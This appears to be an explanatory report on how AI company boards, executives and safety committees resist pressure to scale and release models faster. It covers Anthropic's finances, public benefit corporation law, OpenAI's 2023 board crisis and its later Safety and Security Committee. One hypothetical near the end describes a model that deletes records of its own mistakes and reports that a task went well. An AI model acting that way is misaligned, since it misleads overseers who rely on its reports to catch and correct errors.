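# How Leaders and Boards at AI Companies Restrain Pressure to Scale and Deploy Faster

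## Where the pressure to scale comes from, and who inside a company can refuse it

Frontier models are among the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in existence when they are built. A handful of companies develop them, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Developers use computing power, or compute, to train and run models. Scaling means training models with more compute or expanding the capacity to serve them. Executives and directors decide how large the next model will be, how long staff will test it and when customers will get it. They can hold back by postponing a release, limiting who may use a model, pausing a training run or buying less compute than they could.

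Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In a podcast interview, he also described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" on the company (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*).

### The sources of pressure

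Investors in an AI developer pay for profits that mostly do not exist yet. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 against revenue of $13 billion, according to Financial Times figures relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Investors nonetheless valued it at $852 billion by the time it filed for an initial public offering (IPO) in 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Anthropic's valuation rose faster, from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion in May and about $1.5 trillion with its IPO in November, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026).

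That last figure is about 22 times a year's revenue at the pace of the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic took in $17.0 billion. Investors who buy at such a price earn a return only if revenue keeps growing fast and eventually turns into profit. If a model is released even a few months late, they may forecast slower growth and value the company lower. The company must then give up a larger share of itself to raise the same sum. Expectations of growth can become extreme. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), described a 45% increase in revenue over three months as "not good growth".

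Investors may also value a company less because it might show restraint, even before it does. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) raised the possibility that some would discount Anthropic's stock because of its legal commitment to a public purpose. If any did, the shares still sold at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78.

Compute contracts add to the pressure because developers must reserve capacity years ahead and pay for it whether or not a model is ready. By November 2026, Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to its amended filing, as reported in *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would total $68 billion, slightly too little to cover those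 payments even before salaries. Some agreements may require Anthropic to pay for capacity it does not use. Anthropic told prospective shareholders, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

Such contracts also reduce how much a company saves by pausing. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. A company that stops a training run still bears most of the cost, and has to find paying work for the machines or leave them idle. Buying too little capacity can also be expensive. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the company's third-quarter loss, which followed a $974 million operating profit in the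 second quarter, to capacity it had to rent at short notice.

Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitment. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, which was small compared with its obligations. It has been offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum, which would reduce the mismatch.

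A rival's launch date matters a great deal because customers can leave. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in 2024 that there is "a very clear economic advantage to time in the market" with the best model. He added that researchers grow more confident in a model's safety the longer they test it after training, so each week of testing is also a week of lost sales. Amodei has said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company". A company that practices unilateral restraint, slowing down or withholding a product while rivals remain free to continue, bears the whole commercial cost, and the public may gain little if a competitor releases something equally dangerous the following month. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as a refusal to slow frontier development on its own, because most of what the company proposes would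 have to cover the whole industry.

Competition from rivals is a strong argument for launching sooner, but it is also a convenient one. Any developer can make it about any other, and an executive who wants to launch for the money can give the same reason as one who sincerely worries about a less careful competitor. The argument is stronger when there is clear evidence that a rival is close to an equivalent model than when no one else has one.

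Employees press both for faster scaling and for more caution. AI companies pay much of their compensation in shares, which employees may hold for years before they can sell, so a decision that lowers the company's value or delays a share sale directly affects their savings. They are also hard to replace, and rivals want to hire them, so a threat to leave together is credible. Employees who want more caution can make the same threat. Anthropic's seven co-founders had all worked at OpenAI before they left to start it. In May 2024 Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that there is worry about catastrophic or existential risk "within our organization", and some of its employees have voiced such worries in public.

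### Who can say no

The chief executive has the most immediate power to refuse, and can lengthen testing, postpone a launch or cancel a training run, usually without a vote. The board of directors oversees the company and can appoint or dismiss the chief executive. But directors meet only occasionally and get most of their information from management, so they may hear of a doubtful launch late. Dismissing the chief executive is also a drastic response to a disagreement about one model.

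In most companies shareholders elect the board, so a shareholder with a majority of the votes can replace directors who refuse pressure to scale, or protect them. Voting power doesn't have to match financial stake, because a company can issue different share classes, which are types of share with their own voting and economic rights. Founders often use one to keep control after they have sold most of the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its IPO, describes a more unusual arrangement. Its founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single share with no economic rights, while a trust without a financial stake elects most of the directors.

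A board can also give a committee authority over certain decisions. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, has a Safety and Security Committee that can require the company to delay or halt a model's release. Such a committee can stop a release without the more drastic step of dismissing anyone.

An internal safety team usually has the least authority over a model, even though it knows the most about what the model can do. Its members run tests, report the dangers and recommend what to do, but they can only advise unless company rules give them a veto. If the company rejects their advice, they can accept the decision or leave and say why, as Leike did.

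Developers have tried to give such advice more force by deciding in advance what some test results will require. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and which safeguards each requires. Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a specified ability, certain safeguards must be in place before work or release continues. For example, if tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the company must block such requests and protect the model against theft before continuing. Nobody then has to argue again for those safeguards when the safety team finds that ability. However, the company's own staff generally run the tests and judge the results, and the leaders who adopted the policy can amend it.

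### Permission, obligation and the law

Fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty of loyalty and care. In an ordinary company, directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, their decisions must ultimately aim to increase the value of the shareholders' stake. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

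The word "balance" gives directors wide discretion. Under Delaware Code's *§ 365. Duties of directors* (2024), they owe no duty to members of the public on account of the public benefit. They satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

A Delaware court ruled directly on these duties for the first time on July 29, 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the case. A private company that needed money agreed to a financing that would raise its investors' stake from about 25% of the stock to nearly 85%. Other shareholders sued, arguing among other things that the directors had not properly checked the market for better terms. When an ordinary company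 sells control, its directors must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. The judge held that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance all three interests even when selling control, applied the statutory protection and dismissed the claims. The dispute did not involve AI or safety, and a single trial-court decision is weak precedent. But the protection covers any decision that involves balancing these interests, so a board that delayed a model on safety grounds could probably rely on it too.

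A board could probably rely on the form for a launch as well. Israel told TIME that it gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Directors may put safety first at a loss to shareholders without breaching their duty. An obligation would require them to do so in defined circumstances, and someone with the standing and the will would have to enforce it. OpenAI's directors came closer to such an obligation in 2025, when two state attorneys general obtained a commitment that safety decisions would put the company's mission ahead of profit.

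Suppose a fictional developer, Halden, has finished training a model. Its safety team finds that the model sometimes helps test users plan an attack on the controls of a water supply, and asks for eight weeks to fix the problem. A rival will launch in three weeks. The finance chief expects the delay to cost $600 million in sales. After hearing from the safety team and the finance chief, the board votes to wait.

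If Halden is an ordinary company, its directors need to justify waiting by the shareholders' interests. They can, because an attack that investigators traced to the model could bring lawsuits and drive away customers worth far more than $600 million. Courts seldom overturn an informed and disinterested business judgment, so a shareholder's suit would probably fail. The directors would have a weaker defense if their minutes recorded that waiting left shareholders worse off under every forecast and that they chose it purely for the public's sake. If Halden is a public benefit corporation, they can record exactly that, provided they weighed the loss to shareholders.

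Now suppose the board votes to launch in three weeks. The ordinary company's directors can justify the vote by pointing to the sales and the rival. The public benefit corporation's directors can do the same, so long as they informed themselves about the water supply and judged the risk acceptable. People who drink the water cannot sue them for striking the balance badly. Only shareholders, who are likely to profit from the launch, can sue, and they must own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

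### Formal power and usable power

Whichever legal form Halden has, after a vote to wait it is still $600 million short and still faces the same compute bill and the same rival in the market. Formal power is the authority that a statute, a charter or a block of votes confers. Usable power is the part of that authority that remains effective once investors, staff, customers and suppliers react. It can be much smaller than formal power. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023 and did so, but investors and staff secured his return within five days.

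A cash reserve makes it easier for a company to refuse pressure to scale. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion in October 2026, not counting the proceeds of its IPO. That would cover close to two years of compute payments at the coming year's rate. A company with that much cash can lose a quarter's sales and still pay its suppliers, while one that must raise money every year has to persuade investors to keep funding it when it refuses to scale faster. Daniel Colson, who led the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit research group, told TIME in 2024 that if Anthropic's money ran out, its board might have to consider a partnership with a large technology company or some other unwelcome condition. No voting structure removes that choice, but directors who can keep their seats through a bad quarter have more time to look for an alternative.

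To assess a case of restraint, a reader needs to know who had the power to refuse, whether they used it, what the company gave up, and whether the restraint lasted. Evidence of who had the power should come from legal documents and voting rights where these exist, since a chief executive's assurance may lapse when that person leaves. Those with the power used it if their decision changed a schedule, a model's size or who had access. A delay caused by a faulty product or a shortage of computers to run it is poor evidence of restraint, even if the announcement mentions safety.

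Lost sales, departing staff, a lower valuation or a director's lost seat help to distinguish restraint from ordinary business, because they suggest that leaders gave something up. A company that withholds a product it had little prospect of selling has shown little about how it would behave under pressure. Judging whether restraint lasts requires a longer record. A board that halts a launch can be replaced within days, and a company can leave a promise in place for years, then rewrite its condition when a model would first trigger it.

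## OpenAI, November 2023: the board dismisses the chief executive and is reversed in five days

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors needed nobody's permission, and no investor could vote them out. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

### A nonprofit in charge of a business

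Elon Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its directors chose their own successors, as nonprofit directors often do. The directors soon found that donations would not pay for what they planned. In 2019 they moved the business and all its employees into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion. Microsoft's commitment later grew to as much as $13 billion, in return for a 49% stake, according to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (2026). The nonprofit's directors kept full control of the subsidiary.

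The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn only up to a set multiple of their investment, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Investors agreed to a cap of up to 100 times their money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, points out that 100 times Microsoft's $13 billion is $1.3 trillion. At that multiple, OpenAI would have had to become one of the largest companies in the world before the cap limited Microsoft's return. Until then, investors and staff stood to gain from higher profits much as they would in an ordinary company.

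A nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its purpose, which for OpenAI was to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) that benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The independent directors held no shares in the company. OpenAI warned investors in writing that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and that the mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. If the directors neglected the mission, typically only another director or the state attorney general could sue them.

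The board had six members that November. Altman ran the company with Brockman, who was its president and the board's chairman. Ilya Sutskever was the company's chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Dismissing Altman would require the votes of Sutskever and all three independent directors.

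### The five days

Much of what is known about the dismissal comes from the lawsuit Musk v. Altman. Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later started a rival AI company, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in 2026, and most of the people involved in the dismissal testified under oath.

Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He did not think it feasible until several directors left and the majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". After he raised his concerns with the independent directors, they asked for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira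 Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever used a form of disappearing email and kept the memo from Altman, who he believed would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions.

At noon on Friday, November 17, the directors other than Brockman told Altman in a video call that they were dismissing him and removing him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned in protest. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. In that day's announcement (OpenAI, 2023), the board explained its decision in one sentence, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered its work. It gave no example. Murati became interim chief executive. Three senior researchers were also reportedly leaving, including the head of a team that evaluated potential AI risks (SiliconANGLE,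 2023).

Microsoft publicly reaffirmed its commitment to OpenAI and to Murati but privately pressed the board to bring Altman back, as did the venture capital firm Thrive Capital and other investors. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would not survive without him. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". Sutskever recalled Toner answering that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. A company lawyer also tried to pressure Toner with what she considered an intimidation tactic, according to Robison's *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (2023).

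That weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more receptive, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other first.

On Sunday the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. The four remaining directors told staff that dismissing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". In response, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman, along with colleagues, would join it to lead a new AI research team. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that the company had a backup plan. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, it had completed the legal work for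 a subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's staff, according to The American Bazaar. Microsoft assured all OpenAI employees that it had positions for them.

By Monday, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter saying they would leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* reports more than 750 signatures. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

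The dismissal threatened a planned sale of employees' shares. Employees had had few chances to sell their stock, and investors were preparing to buy some of it at a price that valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion. After the dismissal, outside investors began pulling out of such purchases and considered revaluing the company's shares at zero. The sale to Thrive closed in February 2024 and valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. If the number of shares had stayed the same, stock worth $1 million at the earlier valuation would have sold for about $2.8 million.

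The board agreed on November 21 to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the company announced Altman's return the next day. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings but later gave it up over antitrust concerns. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. TIME reported that Anthropic's investors and clients spent the weekend after the dismissal asking whether the same thing could happen there, and that its general counsel assured them it could not.

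### What the directors objected to

Toner said in December 2023 that the directors had dismissed Altman to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". In sworn testimony summarized by Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she attributed the decision to a "pattern of behavior" involving "honesty and candor", not to any single act. She learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board being poorly informed.

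McCauley testified that the directors were hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty. She also increasingly doubted that the nonprofit board had meaningful oversight of the business at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", Piedmont Exedra reported. One of the warning signs for the board was the deployment of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, in India, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. In October 2023, Toner published a paper that criticized OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Altman then misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed. Sutskever thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" and at one point supported removing Toner.

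Murati gave the example most directly related to safety. As OpenAI prepared to release a new model, reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, Altman told her that the legal department had said the company's internal safety board did not need to review it. When asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She had checked with Kwon, who headed the legal department, and found that his account differed from Altman's.

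Sutskever, whose memo included this example, told OpenAI's lawyer under questioning that he had never asked Kwon about it. He did not know whether the safety board had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Several other accusations also came from Murati alone, and he had not checked those either, because "it didn't occur to me". He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". None of this contradicts Murati, who was describing a conversation she had taken part in. But the directors acted partly on a document whose author had not checked its claims, and Sutskever knew of no director who had spoken to the other people it named.

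Altman denied the central charge, testifying "I was not trying to deceive the board", and blamed the dispute on "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. But those claims concerned OpenAI's turn toward profit and did not require the court to decide whether the directors had been right about Altman.

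Murati's position during the crisis is also hard to determine. She supplied much of the evidence against Altman, held his job for two days and then signed the letter demanding his return. When he texted her while he was out to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered, "Sam this is very bad", Fortune (2026) reported.

The law firm WilmerHale, hired by a committee of the new board in December 2023, conducted the only formal inquiry. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors, and found that it "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. WilmerHale judged the board's original statement accurate and the dismissal within the board's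 discretion, but found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry, warning to important stakeholders or a chance for Altman to respond, and that they had not expected to destabilize the company.

The new directors had an obvious interest in a finding that let Altman stay, and they released only a summary. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) noted that the published findings cleared the old board for dismissing Altman while concluding that it should not have done so. The summary describes none of the incidents behind the loss of trust, so an outsider cannot check whether any of them involved safety. Still, its explanation that the board dismissed Altman over a loss of trust deserves considerable weight, because Toner, who had no reason to protect the new board, gave much the same explanation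 under oath.

### Whether money defeated safety

A common interpretation is that financial interests prevailed over concerns about safety. The New York Times concluded that "AI belongs to the capitalists now". The people who forced the board to reverse its decision had a great deal of money at stake, and the directors who left included those most concerned about the dangers of AI.

No safety decision was in dispute. The directors did not dismiss Altman for refusing to delay a model, and they did not order the company to slow down after removing him. If they had won, OpenAI might have become more cautious under Shear or someone else, but no launch or training run depended on the outcome that week.

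The staff letter also does not clearly show a profit motive, because employees had other reasons to sign it. Sutskever signed even though he had wanted Altman gone for a year. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", he testified, according to CTech. He denied having worried about his shares, which were worth about $7 billion by May 2026. Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on long-term AI safety, told the jury that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety. Employees who admired Altman or wanted to sell their shares also had reason to sign. Comparing signatories who held a lot of stock with those who held little would help to separate these motives.

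Another explanation is that the directors lost because they explained their decision badly. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from board members about their reasons, and called the episode "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", Courthouse News reported. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". Most employees had received only one sentence of explanation on Friday and a memo about the mission on Sunday, which gave them little reason to accept the loss of a leader they knew.

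But the directors would have struggled to give a better explanation with the evidence they had. To give examples, they would have had to expose Murati as a source just after making her interim chief executive. They would also have had to defend accusations that nobody had investigated. A proper inquiry would have involved interviewing executives, some of whom would probably have told Altman. The directors kept their plan secret so that he could not organize against them before the dismissal, but this left them without a case ready when he did so afterward. A better explanation might have won over some employees and given Nadella a reason to wait, but it would not have protected the share sale or removed Microsoft's interest in keeping OpenAI's researchers together.

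The other rival explanation, that the dispute was about candor and not how fast OpenAI released its products, has the best support. The board gave candor as its reason on the first day, and WilmerHale, Toner and McCauley later gave versions of the same account. Sutskever's complaint was also about management. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he told the court Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

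But candor and safety are hard to separate here. If directors learn about a product from Twitter, they can't ask for more testing before its release. If the chief executive wrongly tells a colleague that the lawyers have waived a safety review, the review may be skipped without the board's knowledge. The directors were trying to protect their ability to refuse a future launch, although they were not refusing one at the time. Pressure from staff and investors is a much better explanation for the reversal than for the dismissal itself.

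### Why the board could not use its power

If the directors had ignored the letter, they would still have controlled the nonprofit, the subsidiary and OpenAI's contracts. But if everyone who signed had left, only about 70 employees would have remained. The other 700 would have been working for Altman at Microsoft, whose directors have ordinary duties to shareholders and no charitable mission to put first.

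A threat to resign is usually hard to organize because each person who leaves gives up a salary and unsold shares, and gains little if colleagues stay. Microsoft's offer solved most of this problem by promising everyone a job, with the same leaders and the computing power to continue the same work. Each new signature then made signing safer for the next person, because the team would stay together whatever the board did, and remaining at OpenAI became the riskier choice.

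Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's compute. Altman had told an interviewer that if Microsoft cut OpenAI off from its servers, OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed". Much of Microsoft's investment reportedly took the form of credits for its cloud service. The directors could understand, without any threat from Microsoft, that even if they found new researchers, they would still depend on the company that had just hired the old ones.

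Microsoft needed OpenAI too. Its share price fell on news of the dismissal, and Nadella had to reassure customers that their services would continue. He also worried that Altman and Brockman might start a new company or join Google or Musk. But Microsoft could protect itself by hiring OpenAI's staff, while the board had no comparable alternative once its talks with Anthropic failed.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls employees and suppliers "superstakeholders" when they have an investor's interest in profit and also provide something the company cannot run without. OpenAI's founders had designed its structure to keep shareholders from overruling the board, and it did. But OpenAI paid its staff and attracted Microsoft with stakes in future profits, because a young company has little else to offer. Its employees could close the business within days by leaving, which is faster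 than investors in an ordinary company can sue or vote against directors.

Toner was trying to resist this when she replied to the executives. If a company is building something dangerous, a board with a duty to humanity may be right to let it collapse, and a board that will never do so has little to bargain with. Sutskever accepted that letting a company collapse could be right in extreme circumstances, but thought it was "definitely" not right in November 2023. The argument also depends on the dangerous work stopping when the company does. OpenAI's staff had said they would continue the work at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control, so destroying OpenAI would have served the mission only if the move caused a long delay or Microsoft proved more careful.

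Fried and Reiter argue that the directors did too much. They say the board nearly wiped out its investors and also damaged its own mission, because Altman stayed while Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start competing companies. They count both among the more safety-minded leaders. The danger to investors was real but passed within days, and the damage to the mission is less certain. Sutskever testified that he left in 2024 because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company, and he had wanted to remove Altman long before the crisis. Fried and Reiter also doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused such a crisis. They may be right, although an ordinary board can also dismiss a chief executive it no longer believes.

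The directors might have kept more of their power if, instead of dismissing Altman, they had insisted that the safety board review GPT-4 Turbo or demanded advance notice of every launch. Either demand might have annoyed him, but 700 people would probably not have resigned over it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now has a narrower power of this kind. In 2023 the directors would still have needed someone to tell them about a launch in time, and they dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him to do that.

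## OpenAI's safety committee after the 2025 restructuring

Six months after Altman's return, OpenAI's directors created a Safety and Security Committee and made Altman a member. The committee could only give advice at first, but by October 2025 it could halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had made that power a condition of letting OpenAI restructure.

### From advice to a power of delay

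The board formed the committee on May 28, 2024, weeks after Altman dismantled OpenAI's main team for long-term safety research, Fortune (2024) reported. Sutskever and Leike, who had led that team, had just resigned. Bret Taylor chaired the committee, which also included three other directors: Altman, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Five senior employees also served, including the chief scientist and the head of security. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board, according to OpenAI (2024). Altman would therefore help write recommendations about projects he ran and then consider them as a board member.

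Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command, joined the committee in June 2024. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and studies AI safety, joined while Altman was still a member. On September 16, 2024, Altman stepped down from the committee and OpenAI made it an independent body of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members.

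OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that executives would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with any safety concerns, but it would exercise this authority "along with the full board". Altman still sat on the board, so it mattered whether the committee could order a delay by itself. The day before the announcement, the directors had defined the committee's authority in a written resolution, which OpenAI has not published.

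### What the attorneys general obtained

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and spent its money on causes such as health care and education. State attorneys general supervise charities and could have challenged the plan in court. Delaware had authority because the nonprofit was incorporated there, and California because the nonprofit had its headquarters and assets there. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for about 20 commitments from OpenAI.

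The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the stock, worth about $130 billion, and a special class of shares, Class N. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Class N shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or, with some exceptions, issue new shares that carry a vote for directors.

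Other shareholders can remove directors too. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points to a clause in the company's charter that lets shareholders dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. If the Foundation voted its 26% against a dismissal, about nine in ten of the remaining votes would have to support it. The Foundation could then choose the replacement.

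The term most relevant to the pace of releases requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance its mission against other interests, but on these issues OpenAI Group's directors may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". They therefore could not justify an early launch by the sales it would save, as the directors of Halden, the fictional developer, could do with their $600 million.

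Directors could still argue that an early launch serves the mission. They may sincerely believe that humanity is better off if OpenAI stays ahead of less careful rivals, and that it needs revenue to do so. The rule excludes profit for its own sake, but a court would struggle to distinguish that motive from a belief that OpenAI must win for everyone's benefit.

The memorandum places the Safety and Security Committee under the Foundation, outside the company. OpenAI Group must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions. The committee can require safeguards and halt a model's release, even if the model has passed every test in the company's safety framework. The committee is therefore more flexible than an if-then commitment, because it can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when the company wrote its thresholds.

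The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of the company. The chair can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives all the information that board gets, including any additional information on safety. Helen Toner learned about ChatGPT from Twitter while she was on OpenAI's board. As chair, Zico Kolter should at least hear of a launch when the company's directors do, although executives still decide much of what those directors hear.

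Enforcement depends on which document contains the term.

| Term | Who can enforce it |
| --- | --- |
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only the mission | The Foundation, by removing directors; large shareholders, in court; the attorneys general |
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The Foundation, under the company's charter; the attorneys general, if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission in using this power |
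| The committee can require safeguards or halt a release | The Foundation, under its contract with the company; the attorneys general |
| The committee's chair can observe the company's board | The attorneys general, if the company shuts the chair out |

Disputes over the California memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The Foundation signed it, so California would most naturally sue the Foundation for failing to control the company. A deputy general counsel of OpenAI's operating company signed on the Foundation's behalf, which suggests that the two organizations are barely separate. The memorandum gives employees and the public no right to sue. Kathleen Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, has said that her office is "not shy to go into the courtroom" for the public's benefit.

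### A launch the committee wants to delay

Suppose OpenAI has scheduled a launch for March 1. On February 10, executives brief the committee on the safety tests. In a few of them, the model deleted records of its own mistakes and reported that the task had gone well. This behavior isn't serious enough to reach any threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework, and staff recommend going ahead with the launch. Kolter wants six more weeks of testing.

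He can begin by asking for more data. If the company waits for the committee to finish its review, the launch is delayed without a vote. He can ask without accusing anyone, and executives can tell customers that testing is taking longer than expected.

If the executives insist on March 1, the committee can vote. Members may weigh the harm the model could do against the good of having it sooner, but they may not count the sales OpenAI would lose. Suppose the committee has five members and decides by simple majority. If three vote to wait, the contract with the Foundation obliges the company to hold the model back.

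Executives who wanted to contest the decision would probably argue that a model that covers up its mistakes has a quality problem rather than a safety problem. The committee's approval right covers only "safety and security", which the memorandum does not define. The contract may define it, but OpenAI has not published it. If the company's interpretation prevailed, its directors could go back to balancing the mission against shareholders' financial interests, and the committee could only try to persuade them.

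If the company launched the model on March 1 anyway, the Foundation could sue under the contract and ask a court to order its withdrawal. It could also remove some of the company's directors and appoint others who would dismiss the chief executive. The committee would probably need the support of the Foundation's full board for either step. In September 2026 that board had eleven members, nine of whom, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Kolter and the other director who served only the Foundation would need four of those nine to join them.

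If the Foundation's board refused to act, the attorneys general could ask a court to compel it, but only once they knew what had happened. The Foundation must notify California before materially changing the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require anyone to report that the company has overridden an individual decision. Senior executives meet the attorney general's staff quarterly, and directors from the Foundation are available twice a year, so the model could be on sale for weeks before the subject came up. Kolter could call the attorney general's office on the first day, and that possibility is probably a stronger deterrent than the lawsuit.

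### What the committee has done

Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could request delays "until certain mitigations are met". According to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), he declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. He also said the agreements with the attorneys general largely confirmed powers the committee already had.

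Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said its requests for information had ended up delaying a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the testimony from the trial transcript.

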